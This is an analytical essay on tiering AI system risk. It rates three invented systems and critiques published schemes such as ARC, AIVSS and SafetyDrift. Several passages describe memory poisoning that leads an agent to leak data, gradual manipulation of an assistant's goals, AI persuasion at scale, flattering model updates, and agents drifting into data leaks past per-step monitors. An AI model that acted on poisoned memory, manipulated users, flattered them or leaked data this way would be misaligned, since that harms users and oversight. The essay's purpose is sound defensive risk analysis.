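A count of users suits the companion, because its users are the people it could harm. For the loan model, the assessor should count the 50,000 applicants rather than the handful of loan officers who use it. It is easy to count the wrong group. The Council of Europe's smallest example, a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, gives the charity's 60 employees as the only figure, although the people at risk are the survivors.

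The office agent has 200 users, but it also writes to people outside the firm. If it writes to 30 different clients or suppliers for each employee, it reaches 6,000 more people.

A count of the people a system reaches also needs a time period. OpenAI reports weekly users, the Digital Services Act uses a monthly average, and the loan model's figure is for a year. A service with a million users a week may have several million over a year if its users change from week to week. A year is a sensible default for comparing systems because it includes people who use a system only occasionally.

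The supplier of a shared model has to count the people the model reaches across all its customers. If 30 banks bought the same loan model and each used it to score 50,000 applications a year, a flaw in it could affect up to 1.5 million applications a year. If one bank wrongly refused an applicant whom a different model could have approved, the next bank might refuse her for the same reason, and neither bank would see this in its own records.

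### Persuasion at second hand

Some people are affected only because a system influenced someone else, and they are the hardest to count. How many there are depends partly on how persuasive AI systems can be. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

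The comparison with canvassers understates the difference in total influence. Suppose a canvasser speaks to 50 people a day and persuades one of them. A system three times as effective would persuade three out of 50, a modest gain, but if it spoke to 5 million people it would persuade 300,000. That increase comes mostly from the number of conversations, since a system no more effective than the canvasser would still persuade 100,000.

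This arithmetic assumes that the system pushes everyone in the same direction. If it agreed with each user's existing politics, it might harden opinions on both sides without changing the result of an election. But a system that pushed users toward one side could reverse a 100,000-vote margin by getting just over 50,000 people to switch, which is about 1% of 5 million users. The result would affect everyone in the country, including people who have never used a chatbot. The study does not show that a companion or a search assistant would shift votes by accident, and its findings on donations may not carry over to votes. Still, it shows that assessors can't dismiss influence as too weak to matter when a system has millions of users.

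A workable rule is to count the system's users, the people it helps make decisions about, and the people who receive its output. The assessor adds others only if there is a specific route by which harm would reach them, such as an election or contact with an infected patient, because counting everyone a user might influence would put almost any popular product in the top band. The assessor also records how rough the estimate is.

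### The objection from small groups

A headcount can make the people most at risk look unimportant. A chatbot for survivors of domestic violence might serve 300 people a year, and if it revealed where one of them lived, that person could be killed. Any scale based on reach would put it in the lowest band, far below an app that suggests recipes to 2 million people.

Reach is only one of the ratings. The severity of the harm belongs under decision impact, where this chatbot would rate 3 if a survivor's safety depended on its advice. The scoring by Leslie and colleagues also protects small groups to some extent. A catastrophic harm that is very likely to affect fewer than 10,000 people scores 4 + 0.5 + 4 = 8.5, well inside their top category. Small groups lose this protection only if someone lets a low rating for reach cancel a high one for impact.

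The objection is stronger when the harm is spread unevenly within a large population. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses 1,000 of its 50,000 applicants, an error rate of 2%. If 200 of those refusals are among the 1,000 applicants who recently immigrated, the error rate is 20% for them and about 1.6% for everyone else. Neither the headcount nor the overall error rate would show this difference. A system that reaches few people can also reach everyone in a group, such as a tutoring program that serves all 400 deaf pupils in a region. If it teaches badly, there may be no deaf pupil nearby who learned another way.

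It is better to base the reach rating only on the number of people reached, and to record next to it which groups the system affects and what share of each group it reaches. If the rating also rose whenever a system served vulnerable people, a 3 could mean either 5 million users or 400 deaf pupils, which call for different precautions. The current HUDERIA model similarly has separate questions about vulnerable groups and about children.

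### Rating the three systems

Three bands are enough for illustration:

- A system is rated 1 if it affects fewer than 10,000 people a year.
- It is rated 2 if it affects between 10,000 and 1 million.
- It is rated 3 if it affects more than 1 million.

This scale uses the lowest and highest limits from the proposal by Leslie and colleagues and merges their two middle bands. The limits are conventions, and a system with 10,000 users differs little from one with 9,999. A small hospital network might choose lower limits, and a company with a billion customers would need a fourth band to distinguish between its products.

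The loan model is rated 2 because it assesses 50,000 applicants a year. Counting the families who would have lived in the houses might triple that number, but the rating would still be 2. If 30 banks shared the model, the bank would still rate its own use 2, but the supplier should rate the model 3.

The companion rates 3 because it has 5 million users. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, that would be 7,500 people. The true share could be higher, since a companion may attract lonelier users than a general assistant. Crisis conversations already needed separate planning because of the companion's low rating for decision impact, and the number of people who may be at risk is a further reason for it. The companion is far below the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users, even if all its users live in the EU.

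The office agent rates 1 because the firm's 200 employees and their 6,000 outside contacts together number fewer than 10,000. If the firm let the agent write to a mailing list of 40,000 customers, the rating would rise to 2 on the day the agent sent the first message.

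## Combining the ratings into a tier

The three invented systems now have four ratings each:

| Invented system | Decision impact | Persistence | Relationship depth | Population reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Companion chatbot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Office agent | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Anyone can compare three profiles by eye, but a bank with 400 AI systems needs a rule for deciding which go to its risk committee, and every team has to apply it the same way. Such a rule usually combines the ratings into a tier. There are several ways to do this, and they rank the three systems differently.

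### The nearest published schemes

No published scheme seems to rate all four properties. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* comes closest. It rates the scope of an agent's decisions, its persistence and its "blast radius", which ranges from a single user to a whole enterprise or the public. It has no dimension for relationship, probably because few people grow attached to agents that do internal business tasks such as invoicing.

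Other schemes each cover only some of the four ratings. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, record an agent's impact on customers and markets and the range of people it affects, but do not rate memory or relationships. The Relate scale by Pasandi and Pasandi combines memory and relationship but leaves out what a system decides and how many people use it. *AI and Human Oversight* covers only influence and consequence. An organisation that wants all four ratings in one tier has to decide for itself how to combine them.

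### Averages, products and weighted sums

The companion's ratings average 2.5, while the loan model and the office agent both average 1.75. The tie is hard to defend, because a wrong refusal by the loan model can keep a family from buying a house. Averaging lets the model's low ratings for memory and relationship offset its high rating for impact, even though a lack of memory doesn't make a wrong refusal less harmful.

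Averaging also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 3. Suppose one system rates 3 for impact and 1 for everything else, and another rates 2, 2, 2 and 1. The averages are 1.5 and 1.75, so the system with no severe rating comes out as riskier. But the digits are only labels for minor, moderate and severe, and an organisation could have used 10 for severe instead. The averages would then be 3.25 and 1.75, which reverses the order. Statisticians call a scale like this ordinal, because it ranks the categories without measuring the distances between them.

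Multiplying the ratings gives 6 for the loan model and the office agent, and 27 for the companion. Multiplying makes sense if the underlying quantities multiply. For example, if a fault harms every user equally, twice as many users means twice as much harm. But ratings are a poor substitute for those quantities. A reach rating of 3 means at least a hundred times as many people as a rating of 1, yet it only triples the product. There is also no reason to think that tripling a persistence rating triples the harm from a wrong decision.

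A weighted sum lets an organisation give some ratings more importance than others. If decision impact gets 70% of the weight and the other three dimensions get 10% each, the loan model scores 2.5, the office agent 1.9 and the companion 1.6. Rating on impact alone would give the same order. With equal weights, the companion comes first. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, the loan model overtakes the companion once impact has more than about 45% of the weight. The ratings don't determine whether impact should have more or less than that, so whoever sets the weights largely decides the ranking. Others can at least challenge the weights if they are written down.

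### A weighted formula for agents in banks

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a formula for AI agents in financial institutions that combines a product with a weighted sum:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

I is the worst financial or operational harm that a wrong output could cause, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is a score for the agent's tools, with a maximum of 20. Each tool adds to T according to what it can do:

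| Type of tool | Points per tool |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads external data | 1 |
| Makes reversible changes | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer | 5 |

The highest possible score is 38. A score of 28.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 1, a score from 15.2 up to 28.5 puts it in Tier 2, and anything lower puts it in Tier 3. Tier 1 is the riskiest here, whereas in ARC it is the safest. Tier 1 agents must pass tests with hostile inputs and supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning before they run, while Tier 3 agents need only a check on the distribution of their outputs.

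The maximum on T limits how much an agent's score can rise because it has many tools. One of the 17 agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation indexes documents with 60 tools that can only read internal data. It has an impact rating of 2 and an autonomy rating of 1. Without a maximum, adding the tool points to I × A would give it a score of 32, close to the scores of agents that execute trades. With the maximum and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

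A drawback of the formula is that it gives low scores to agents with high impact and low autonomy. If impact is 10 and autonomy is 1, the score cannot exceed 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14, so the agent always lands in the lowest tier. The definitions rule out this combination, because an impact of 10 means that an agent can write directly to a trading or credit system without a person's confirmation, and an autonomy of 1 means that a person confirms everything. The impact scale therefore already includes some autonomy, so the formula partly counts autonomy twice.

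An autonomy of 2 avoids the contradiction. At this level, an agent's actions go ahead after a delay unless someone intervenes. Suppose such an agent has an impact of 10 and one tool, which executes trades. Its score is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14, which puts it in the lowest tier with the document indexer. If the bank then lets it read ten internal dashboards, its score rises to 16, which moves it to Tier 2, although reading dashboards is less dangerous than executing trades. Narayanan and Nagaraj claim to prove that the breadth of an agent's tools can never raise its tier by itself. Their argument works for agents like the indexer, whose score is otherwise low, but not for agents already near a cut-off.

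The formula is also very sensitive to how people actually use a system. Under its definitions, a system whose recommendations inform a human decision-maker has an impact of about 5. If a loan officer approves each decision, the loan model's autonomy is 1 and its score is about 3. If officers in practice accept every recommendation, an assessor could argue for an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 5, which gives a score of 30 and puts the model in the top tier. The assessor cannot use the formula to determine which description is true, or the simulation to check whether the cut-offs match real losses.

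### Adding to a security score

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, runs AIVSS, the scoring scheme for security weaknesses to which CERT/CC's memory levels belong. Version 0.8 starts from a CVSS score, the software industry's standard rating of a security flaw from 0 to 10, and adds to it if the flaw is in an AI agent:

- Increase = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
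- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + increase) × mitigation factor

The ten factors include autonomy, tools and persistence, and each scores 0, 0.5 or 1. For persistence, 0 means stateless, 0.5 means memory within a session, and 1 means memory that lasts across sessions. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 with weak safeguards, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

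In one worked example about memory, a disgruntled employee plants false information in the database that a company's public-relations AI agent relies on, and the agent leaks internal data. The flaw has a medium CVSS score of 5.8. The ten factors add up to 7.5, so the increase is 4.2 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 3.06. With weak safeguards, the final score is 8.9, near the top of the "high" band.

Because the increase is a share of the distance to 10, low ratings on the ten factors can't lower a severe flaw's score, which is an advantage over an average. But all ten factors count equally, whatever the flaw. If the persistence factor in this example were 0 instead of 1, the score would fall only from 8.9 to 8.4, even though the attack works by corrupting the agent's memory. In practice the CVSS score would probably fall too, since planted information that didn't last would do less damage. The mitigation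 factor has a much larger effect. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which would lower it to 5.9 in this example. The highest possible score with strong safeguards is therefore 6.7, which is still medium.

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so users should not average them and should treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent because both are critical. The same caution applies to the ten factor ratings behind each score, because adding them up assumes that the step from "none" to "partial" matters as much as the step from "partial" to "full", and that each step matters as much for memory as for autonomy.

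OWASP also tells users to examine the factors that make up the total score. In another of its examples, an attacker gradually changes the goals of a long-running assistant. The underlying flaw scores only 2.1, but the final score is 7.1, almost entirely because of the assistant's memory and other properties. OWASP advises restricting those properties, since repairing the flaw alone would barely reduce the risk. A security team can follow this advice only if it has kept the factor scores as well as the total.

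AIVSS rates security flaws, but a system can do harm without having any. The companion, for example, might leave a user dependent on it even if it has no security flaws.

### ARC and the highest-rating rule

The highest-rating rule sets the tier by the highest rating on any single dimension. It needs no weights and avoids unequal steps, because the highest rating stays the highest whether the top label is 3 or 10. But it assumes that a 3 on one dimension is about as serious as a 3 on another.

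ARC, which Hannah Liu, Rhea Saxena and Shiv Asthana of the Responsible AI Institute published in July 2026, is a detailed example. It rates an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions:

| Dimension | 1 (low) | 2 (medium) | 3 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person takes part in every action | The agent acts, but a person can intervene | No real-time oversight |
| Decision scope | The task at hand | One function or domain | The whole enterprise |
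| Temporal coupling | Isolated actions | Chains of actions | Continuous feedback loops |
| Action authority | Reads or advises | Creates or changes content | Executes transactions |
| System reach | One internal system | Several internal systems | Other domains or third parties |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | A team or department | The enterprise or the public |
| Persistence | Stateless | Memory within a session | Long-term memory |
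| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Partly reversible | Irreversible or cascading |
| Control authority | Works alone | Supervises other agents | Directs fleets of agents |
| Data sensitivity | Public or not sensitive | Internal or confidential | Regulated or most valuable |
| Aggregation risk | Doesn't combine data | Combines some data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences |
| Data egress paths | Restricted outputs | Several controlled outputs | Several tools or external routes |

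Liu, Saxena and Asthana also record the agent's autonomy on the five-level scale by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, where the user only observes at level 5. An agent is in the high tier if any dimension rates 3 or its autonomy level is 5. It is in the medium tier if its highest rating is 2 or its average is at least 1.5, and in the low tier if every rating is 1. Autonomy levels 3 and 4 can raise a borderline agent from low to medium. A system of several agents has the highest tier of any agent in it.

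The paper justifies the average as a way of telling medium risk from low, but the average never changes an agent's tier. An average of 1.5 requires at least one rating of 2 or more, and a single 2 already puts the agent in the medium tier. The same is true if the assessor leaves out dimensions that don't apply.

To show the rule at work, the paper rates seven typical kinds of agent:

| Agent type | Average | Dimensions rated 3 | Tier |
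|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous agent | 2.33 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | High |
| Tool-using agent | 2.08 | System reach, data egress paths | High |
| Physical agent, such as a self-driving car | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | High |
| Decision support system | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | High |
| Transaction agent | 1.25 | None | Medium |
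| Knowledge assistant | 1.17 | None | Medium |
| Coding assistant that completes lines | 1.17 | None | Medium |

Some scores in the table are doubtful, such as the transaction agent's 1 for action authority. Even so, the table shows that the rule keeps a single serious risk from being averaged away. The decision support system, for example, has a low average score but may handle medical or financial records. A weakness of the rule is that it puts a self-driving car in the same tier as a tool that advises a clinician.

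No example is in the low tier, and few real agents could be, because an agent is low only if all twelve of its ratings are 1. That is one of 531,441 possible combinations. A chatbot that can recall the user's previous message is at least medium, because memory within a session is enough for a 2 on persistence. Any agent that reads an internal document is also at least medium.

Adding dimensions makes the rule stricter, because each gives a system another chance to rate 3. If a system had an independent 10% chance of rating 3 on each dimension, about 34% of systems would be in the high tier with four dimensions and about 72% with twelve. Real ratings are not independent, but adding dimensions still puts more systems in the high tier. A scheme with many dimensions can easily put most of an organisation's agents in a tier meant for exceptions.

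Liu, Saxena and Asthana argue that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. They expect critics to call this rule too strict, and they acknowledge that some valuable tools have high-risk features, such as software that listens to consultations in Britain's National Health Service and saves clinicians time. But they argue that finding such features early lets developers build in safeguards, and that products which ignore governance will not survive once there are binding rules.

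The first part of this answer argues well against averaging, but it doesn't show that every system with a single 3 needs the same tier, or that a review board can give 300 "high" systems proper attention. The paper offers no evidence for the prediction about long-term survival.

The highest-rating rule, applied to the four ratings in this example, puts the loan model, the companion and the office agent all in tier 3. Each result is justified, but a committee can't tell from the tier alone what kind of attention each system needs. The rule can also weaken an operator's incentive to improve a system. If the companion's operator gave users proper control over its memory, its persistence rating could fall to 2, but its tier would stay at 3 because of its ratings for relationship depth and reach.

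### Grids, and Cox's criticism of them

A lookup grid assigns a tier to each combination of ratings, so its designers can decide each combination separately. This helps when one property matters only if another is present. *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix* (2024) points out that not every AI system in a critical sector is critical. A hospital might use one program to choose drug doses and another to plan the canteen menu. A grid can put only the dosing program in the top tier, while a sum would add the same points to both programs for being used in a hospital.

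The drawback of a grid is that it grows quickly with each added dimension. With three levels per dimension, a grid needs 9 cells for two dimensions and 81 for four, and it would need more than half a million for ARC's twelve. Most grids therefore use only two dimensions, which in risk management are usually likelihood and severity.

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published a mathematical critique of such grids, called risk matrices. He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can fall into the same cell, and a smaller risk can get a higher rating than a larger one.

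Suppose a matrix treats a likelihood above 50% as high and a loss above £500,000 as high. It rates a risk as low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are. A 65% chance of losing £100,000 is a medium risk, with an expected loss of £65,000. A 40% chance of losing £400,000 is a low risk, although its expected loss is £160,000. A manager who followed these ratings would spend money first on the risk with the smaller expected loss.

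Such errors are most common where severe harms are rare and frequent harms are mild. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, describes this pattern as quite common in practice. Cox showed that in such cases a matrix can be worse than ranking the risks at random. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which a matrix ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order. It proposes calculating risks from attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that could lead to a harm. This works well for risks with known probabilities, but nobody has reliable probabilities for a user's growing dependence on an AI companion.

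Cox's criticism applies only partly to the four ratings in this example. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives an expected loss, and a risk matrix is wrong if it contradicts that figure. No agreed formula combines impact, persistence, relationship and reach into total harm, so nobody can calculate the correct order of the systems and count the mistakes. Cox's point about lost detail still applies, because systems of very different sizes can share a rating for reach.

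Cox also proposed that a matrix is usable only if every risk in its top category is larger than every risk in its bottom one. Without a formula, an organisation can test this by judgement, asking reviewers who haven't seen the tiers to rank a few systems that its staff know well from the top and bottom tiers. If the reviewers rank a bottom-tier system above a top-tier one, either the grid leaves something out or the reviewers have missed something.

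### A grid that separates the three systems

A small grid can preserve most of what the highest-rating rule loses. One axis is decision impact. The other is the highest of the remaining three ratings:

| Decision impact | Highest other rating: 1 | Highest other rating: 2 | Highest other rating: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | | Loan model | |
| 2 | | | Office agent |
| 1 | | | Companion chatbot |

The loan model is at (3, 2), the office agent at (2, 3) and the companion at (1, 3). This grid is an illustration and doesn't come from any standard. It has two axes because decision impact concerns the harm from a single error, whereas the other three ratings concern how harm can build up over time or spread to more people. A committee can see from the grid that the loan model needs attention mainly for its decisions, and the companion mainly for its memory, persistence and reach.

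Taking the highest of three ratings still hides some differences. The companion and the office agent both have a 3 on the second axis, but the office agent's comes only from persistence, while the companion rates 3 for persistence, relationship and reach. The simplest remedy is to write the reason next to the number, so that the office agent's position becomes "2, and 3 for persistence". The second axis is also fairly strict, because 19 of the 27 possible combinations of the three ratings contain at least one 3.

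The grid also doesn't show whether (3, 2) is worse than (1, 3). A bank that can review only one system this month has to decide whether wrongful refusals matter more to it than the slow effects of an AI companion. It could make the same choice by setting weights, but that would make the choice harder to see. If the bank doesn't need to rank the two, it can send any system with a 3 on either axis for review and choose reviewers to suit that axis.

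### The case for keeping the profile

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, argue that tiers are useful but should rest on dimensions that organisations continue to measure separately. They call this dimensional governance and compare it to body mass index, which doctors calculate from height and weight, with cut-offs of 25 for overweight and 30 for obese. If medical opinion changes, doctors can move a cut-off without weighing everyone again.

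If the bank decided next year that a persistence rating of 2 should trigger a privacy review, it could identify the affected systems from its recorded ratings within minutes. If it had kept only the tiers, it would have to assess all 400 systems again.

Engin and Hand propose three dimensions: who has the authority to decide, how independently the system operates, and who is accountable when something goes wrong. Their examples show that the safeguards a system needs depend on how these combine. A fraud-detection program can run with little supervision if it only flags suspicious payments for a person to check, but it needs stronger safeguards if it can decline payments itself, even though it operates just as independently. Engin and Hand would use legal tiers, such as those of the EU AI Act, to set a minimum, and separate measurements to adjust oversight within each tier.

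One objection is that movable cut-offs make it hard for companies to plan. Engin and Hand accept that changing rules too often causes confusion, but reply that companies would still be certain about the process, because they would know the dimensions, the current cut-offs and the procedure for changing them. This only partly answers the objection, since a start-up that has spent two years building a "low-risk" product still loses money if the cut-off moves just before launch. Engin and Hand's comparison with autism illustrates the difficulty, because rates of diagnosis shifted when the diagnostic thresholds changed in 1987 and 1994, though the people had not changed.

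Measurement is also difficult, and Engin and Hand admit that authority, autonomy and accountability have no validated measures yet. They point out that governments rely on constructed figures such as GDP, and that credit scoring began crudely and improved. These precedents are a fair reason to try, but the paper contains no data, so it can't show that assessors would agree on the measurements or that using them would prevent harm.

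A profile also covers only the dimensions its designers thought of. Engin and Hand suggest that a consumer chatbot might score low on all three of their dimensions and need minimal oversight. The companion would fit that description, because it has no authority to make decisions about people. Keeping the ratings separate doesn't reveal the risks of memory or attachment if no rating covers them.

Hsu and colleagues go furthest in refusing to merge ratings. Their working draft of September 2026 describes a profile for each AI agent that a financial institution deploys, and states that the result is "not a scalar score". The profile has four main parts:

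- how autonomously the agent works, from T0 (it can only read or suggest) to T4 (it acts without approval inside fixed limits)
- the setting it is meant for, such as lending or payments
- which of twelve classes of action it may and may not take, from reading data to creating further agents
- the controls that contain it

Six further entries record other risks, including how sensitive its data are, whether its actions are reversible and how many people it affects.

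A single score would hide the differences between two agents that Hsu and colleagues compare. One works entirely by itself but can only read data, while the other drafts wire transfers that a person approves with one click. Under their profile, the reading agent is the safer of the two when judged by actions alone, despite its greater autonomy. Its risk can rise considerably, however, if it reads highly sensitive data. With a profile, someone who knows the bank can decide how to weigh autonomy, actions and data, instead of relying on a formula that sets the weights in advance.

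Even this scheme uses a form of the highest-rating rule in two places. First, an agent that fails a required safety test cannot get a profile, however well it performs on average. Second, each of the profile's four parts has a level for the strength of its evidence, and the profile's headline level is the lowest of the four. The levels are defined by who tests the agent: Level 1 if the institution only describes it, Level 2 if the institution tests it, and Level 3 if an independent assessor tests it. An agent with independent tests of its autonomy, setting and actions, but only a written description of its controls, is therefore at Level 1. Taking the lowest level is reasonable here because all four measure strength of evidence, whereas decision impact and relationship depth measure different kinds of harm.

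Profiles take longer to read than tiers. Four ratings for each of 400 systems make 1,600 ratings, and a busy committee may look only at each system's position on the grid. The bank could reduce that risk by requiring every request for approval to open with the system's highest-rated dimension and the reason for the rating. For the office agent, this would be its memory, which people outside the firm can influence through their messages.

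## Choosing controls and reclassifying a system that changes

The highest-rating rule puts the loan model, the companion and the office agent all in tier 3, but a control that protects people from one may not protect them from the others. Each control interrupts a particular route to harm, and each dimension concerns a different route.

| High rating | How the harm arises | Controls that interrupt it |
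|---|---|---|
| Decision impact | A wrong decision takes effect and stays in force | Review by a person beforehand, and appeal afterwards |
| Persistence | A false or private entry stays in memory and affects later work | Limits on what the system stores and for how long, and a way to undo entries and their effects |
| Relationship depth | A user comes to depend on the system, or turns to it in a crisis | A crisis protocol, reminders about use, and warning before changes of personality |
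| Population reach | One fault affects many people before anyone notices | Staged release, and a quick return to the previous version |

### How well the controls work

Appeals correct only the errors that people contest. Suppose the loan model wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants in a year, one in five of them appeals, and the bank corrects 80% of the refusals appealed. That corrects 160 errors and leaves 840. The bank can find some of the others by having officers re-examine a random sample of refusals. It also needs reviewers who have the power to overturn a refusal and can do so while the house is still for sale.

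The right control for persistence depends on the reason for the rating. A shorter retention period would reduce what a breach of the companion could expose, but it would do little for the office agent, whose main problem is that outsiders can influence its notes. The office agent needs a check before it stores a note, and a log that links each action to the notes that informed it.

Usage reminders can miss the people they are meant for. Someone who talks to the companion for 40 minutes every evening spends about 20 hours a month on it, but under New York's three-hour rule she sees only the reminder at the start of each conversation. A reminder based on weekly use would reach her, but the operator would have to record when she uses the companion, and she might still dismiss the message.

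An operator needs enough staff to carry out a crisis protocol. If 7,500 of the companion's users showed signs of suicidal planning in a week, a half-hour call to each would take 3,750 hours, a full week's work for about 100 staff. An operator without that many staff has to refer users to outside services, and should first ask those services whether they can handle the referrals.

In a staged release, the operator gives a new version to a small group and widens access if nothing goes wrong. The first group has to be large enough to reveal a fault. If a fault seriously affects one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 37% chance of including none of the people affected, while a trial with 50,000 should include about 50. The trial also has to measure the right thing and last long enough. OpenAI's flattering update did well in a small trial because users liked it, and a week-long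 trial of the companion would miss dependence that takes months to develop.

Some controls increase other risks. Monitoring users for signs of dependence and logging an agent's actions both mean storing more information, so an operator who adds either should rate persistence again.

### One set of controls for each tier

Many frameworks attach the same controls to every system in a tier. Under the EU AI Act, for example, every high-risk system must meet requirements on risk management, data governance, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's scheme for banks, the tier determines how many samples of an agent's reasoning the bank must collect.

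A fixed list of controls is easy to audit, and a project team can't negotiate its way out of an inconvenient item. It also gives some protection against a wrong rating. If an assessor overlooked the companion's relationship with its users and chose controls only by dimension, the companion might have no crisis protocol. But a team can complete a fixed list without addressing the main risk. For example, a reviewer could read hundreds of samples of the office agent's reasoning and learn little about who can write to its memory.

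The two approaches work well together. The tier can set minimum controls for every system, such as a named owner, a record of changes, a way to switch the system off and a way for people to report harm. It can also set how thoroughly the organisation tests its controls and who approves them. The dimensions then determine which other controls each system needs.

Having a control in place should not exempt a system from the requirement to have it. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because human oversight is itself a requirement for high-risk systems. The persistence scale used for the three invented systems is more lenient, since an operator can lower a rating from 3 to 2 by showing that its controls work. Those controls then become a condition of the lower rating,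 so the rating must rise again if the operator weakens them.

### How acceptable steps add up

Controls that check one action at a time can fail when the danger lies in the sequence. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, describe an agent that has to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. They track three things: the most sensitive data the agent has seen so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, and whether its latest action can be undone. Under their rules, the task could develop like this:

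| Step | Most sensitive data so far | Most powerful tool so far | Can the latest action be undone? | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the customer database | Internal | Reading | Yes | Safe |
| Reads customers' emails | Sensitive | Reading | Yes | Mild |
| Saves details in a working file | Sensitive | Writing files | Yes | Mild |
| Emails a summary that still contains the raw data | Sensitive | Network | No | Violated |

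A reviewer who saw each step alone might approve all four, because the task requires reading feedback, taking notes and sending a summary. The agent also goes from "mild" to "violated" in one step, so a reviewer who waited for the risk to become critical would act too late.

Data has five levels, from none to credentials such as passwords. The four levels of tool are reading, writing files, running code and using the network. An action can be fully reversible, partly reversible or irreversible. This gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. The levels for data and tools never fall during a task, because an agent that has read a password still has it afterward.

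Twelve rules assign each combination a risk level, with 27 rated safe, 14 mild, 10 elevated, 7 critical and 2 violated. In the two violated combinations, the agent has seen sensitive data or credentials, has used the network, and has just done something irreversible. "Violated" is an absorbing state, so an agent that reaches it stays there for the rest of the task, because it can't undo an action such as sending an email.

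Dividing a task between agents can hide the escalation. An agent that only reads customers' emails counts as "mild", and one that sends messages without seeing any internal data counts as "safe". If the first passes its notes to the second, the pair can leak the same data as the single agent in the example. When agents work together, an assessor should therefore rate them as one system. Mondaq reports that the Commission's draft guidelines take a similar approach to agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

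### Predicting a violation

SafetyDrift is also an attempt to predict violations. It uses a Markov chain, a model in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current one. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated these chances by running an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks, about nine times each, for a total of 357 runs. An agent at "mild" had a 74% chance of staying there at the next step, a 13% chance of rising to "elevated" and a 13% chance of going straight to "violated". Over five steps, its chance of a violation was 46%.

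The risk depended heavily on the type of task:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Debugging code | 67 | 2 |

The researchers used 285 of the runs to build a monitor, with separate probabilities for each type of task, and tested it on the other 72. Of these, 38 contained a violation and 34 did not. They compared the monitor with a keyword filter and with an AI model that judged each step:

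| Method | Violations detected | Safe runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift monitor | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| AI judge that sees one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge that also sees the three latest actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% |

On average, the monitor gave its warning 3.7 steps before the violation, which would leave time to pause the agent and ask a person.

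Much of the monitor's success may come from knowing the type of task. Flagging every communication and data-handling task, without looking at any steps, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is about as good as the monitor. Dhodapkar and Pishori do not report this comparison. Unlike a flag on the whole task, tracking each step could still help an operator decide when to interrupt it.

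The definition of a violation is crude too. The labels depend mostly on which tools the agent used and how sensitive its files were, so an agent that read customer data, removed every personal detail and emailed a summary would count as having leaked data. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the figure for communication tasks. The comparison is also unfair to the AI judges, because the monitor uses the same rules as the labels and the judges do not. An agent can even be classed as "violated" when nothing left the firm, for example if it checks an exchange rate online, opens a customer's record and permanently deletes a file.

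The paper's most alarming result, that every agent will eventually commit a violation if left unsupervised, follows from the design of its model. Every risk level in the model has some route to "violated", so even an unlikely violation becomes certain with unlimited steps. The real runs lasted at most 25 steps, and almost half ended without a violation.

The researchers also made the test fairly easy in one respect by splitting the data by run, since most test runs probably repeat tasks from the monitor's training data. All the tasks took place in a simulated environment. The researchers checked only one other model, Claude Haiku, and its 19 runs showed similar patterns.

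A firm can use the list of states without relying on the predictions. For example, it could require a person to approve any message an agent sends outside the firm after reading sensitive data. This would delay some harmless messages, but it would interrupt the sequence in the customer-feedback example at the last step before the leak.

### Reclassification triggers

Escalation can also happen over months, as an agent collects permissions. To catch it, an organisation needs a list of changes that require a new rating. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sorts the changes that can alter a system's risk into four groups: changes to the model, to the system around it, to its safeguards, and to the organisation's oversight of it. Most of these triggers fit one of those groups:

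| Trigger | Example | Ratings to check first |
|---|---|---|
| New tool or permission | The office agent gains access to the payroll | Decision impact |
| Memory switched on or extended | Other departments' agents can now read the office agent's notes | Persistence |
| New user group | A school offers the companion to its pupils | Relationship depth, decision impact |
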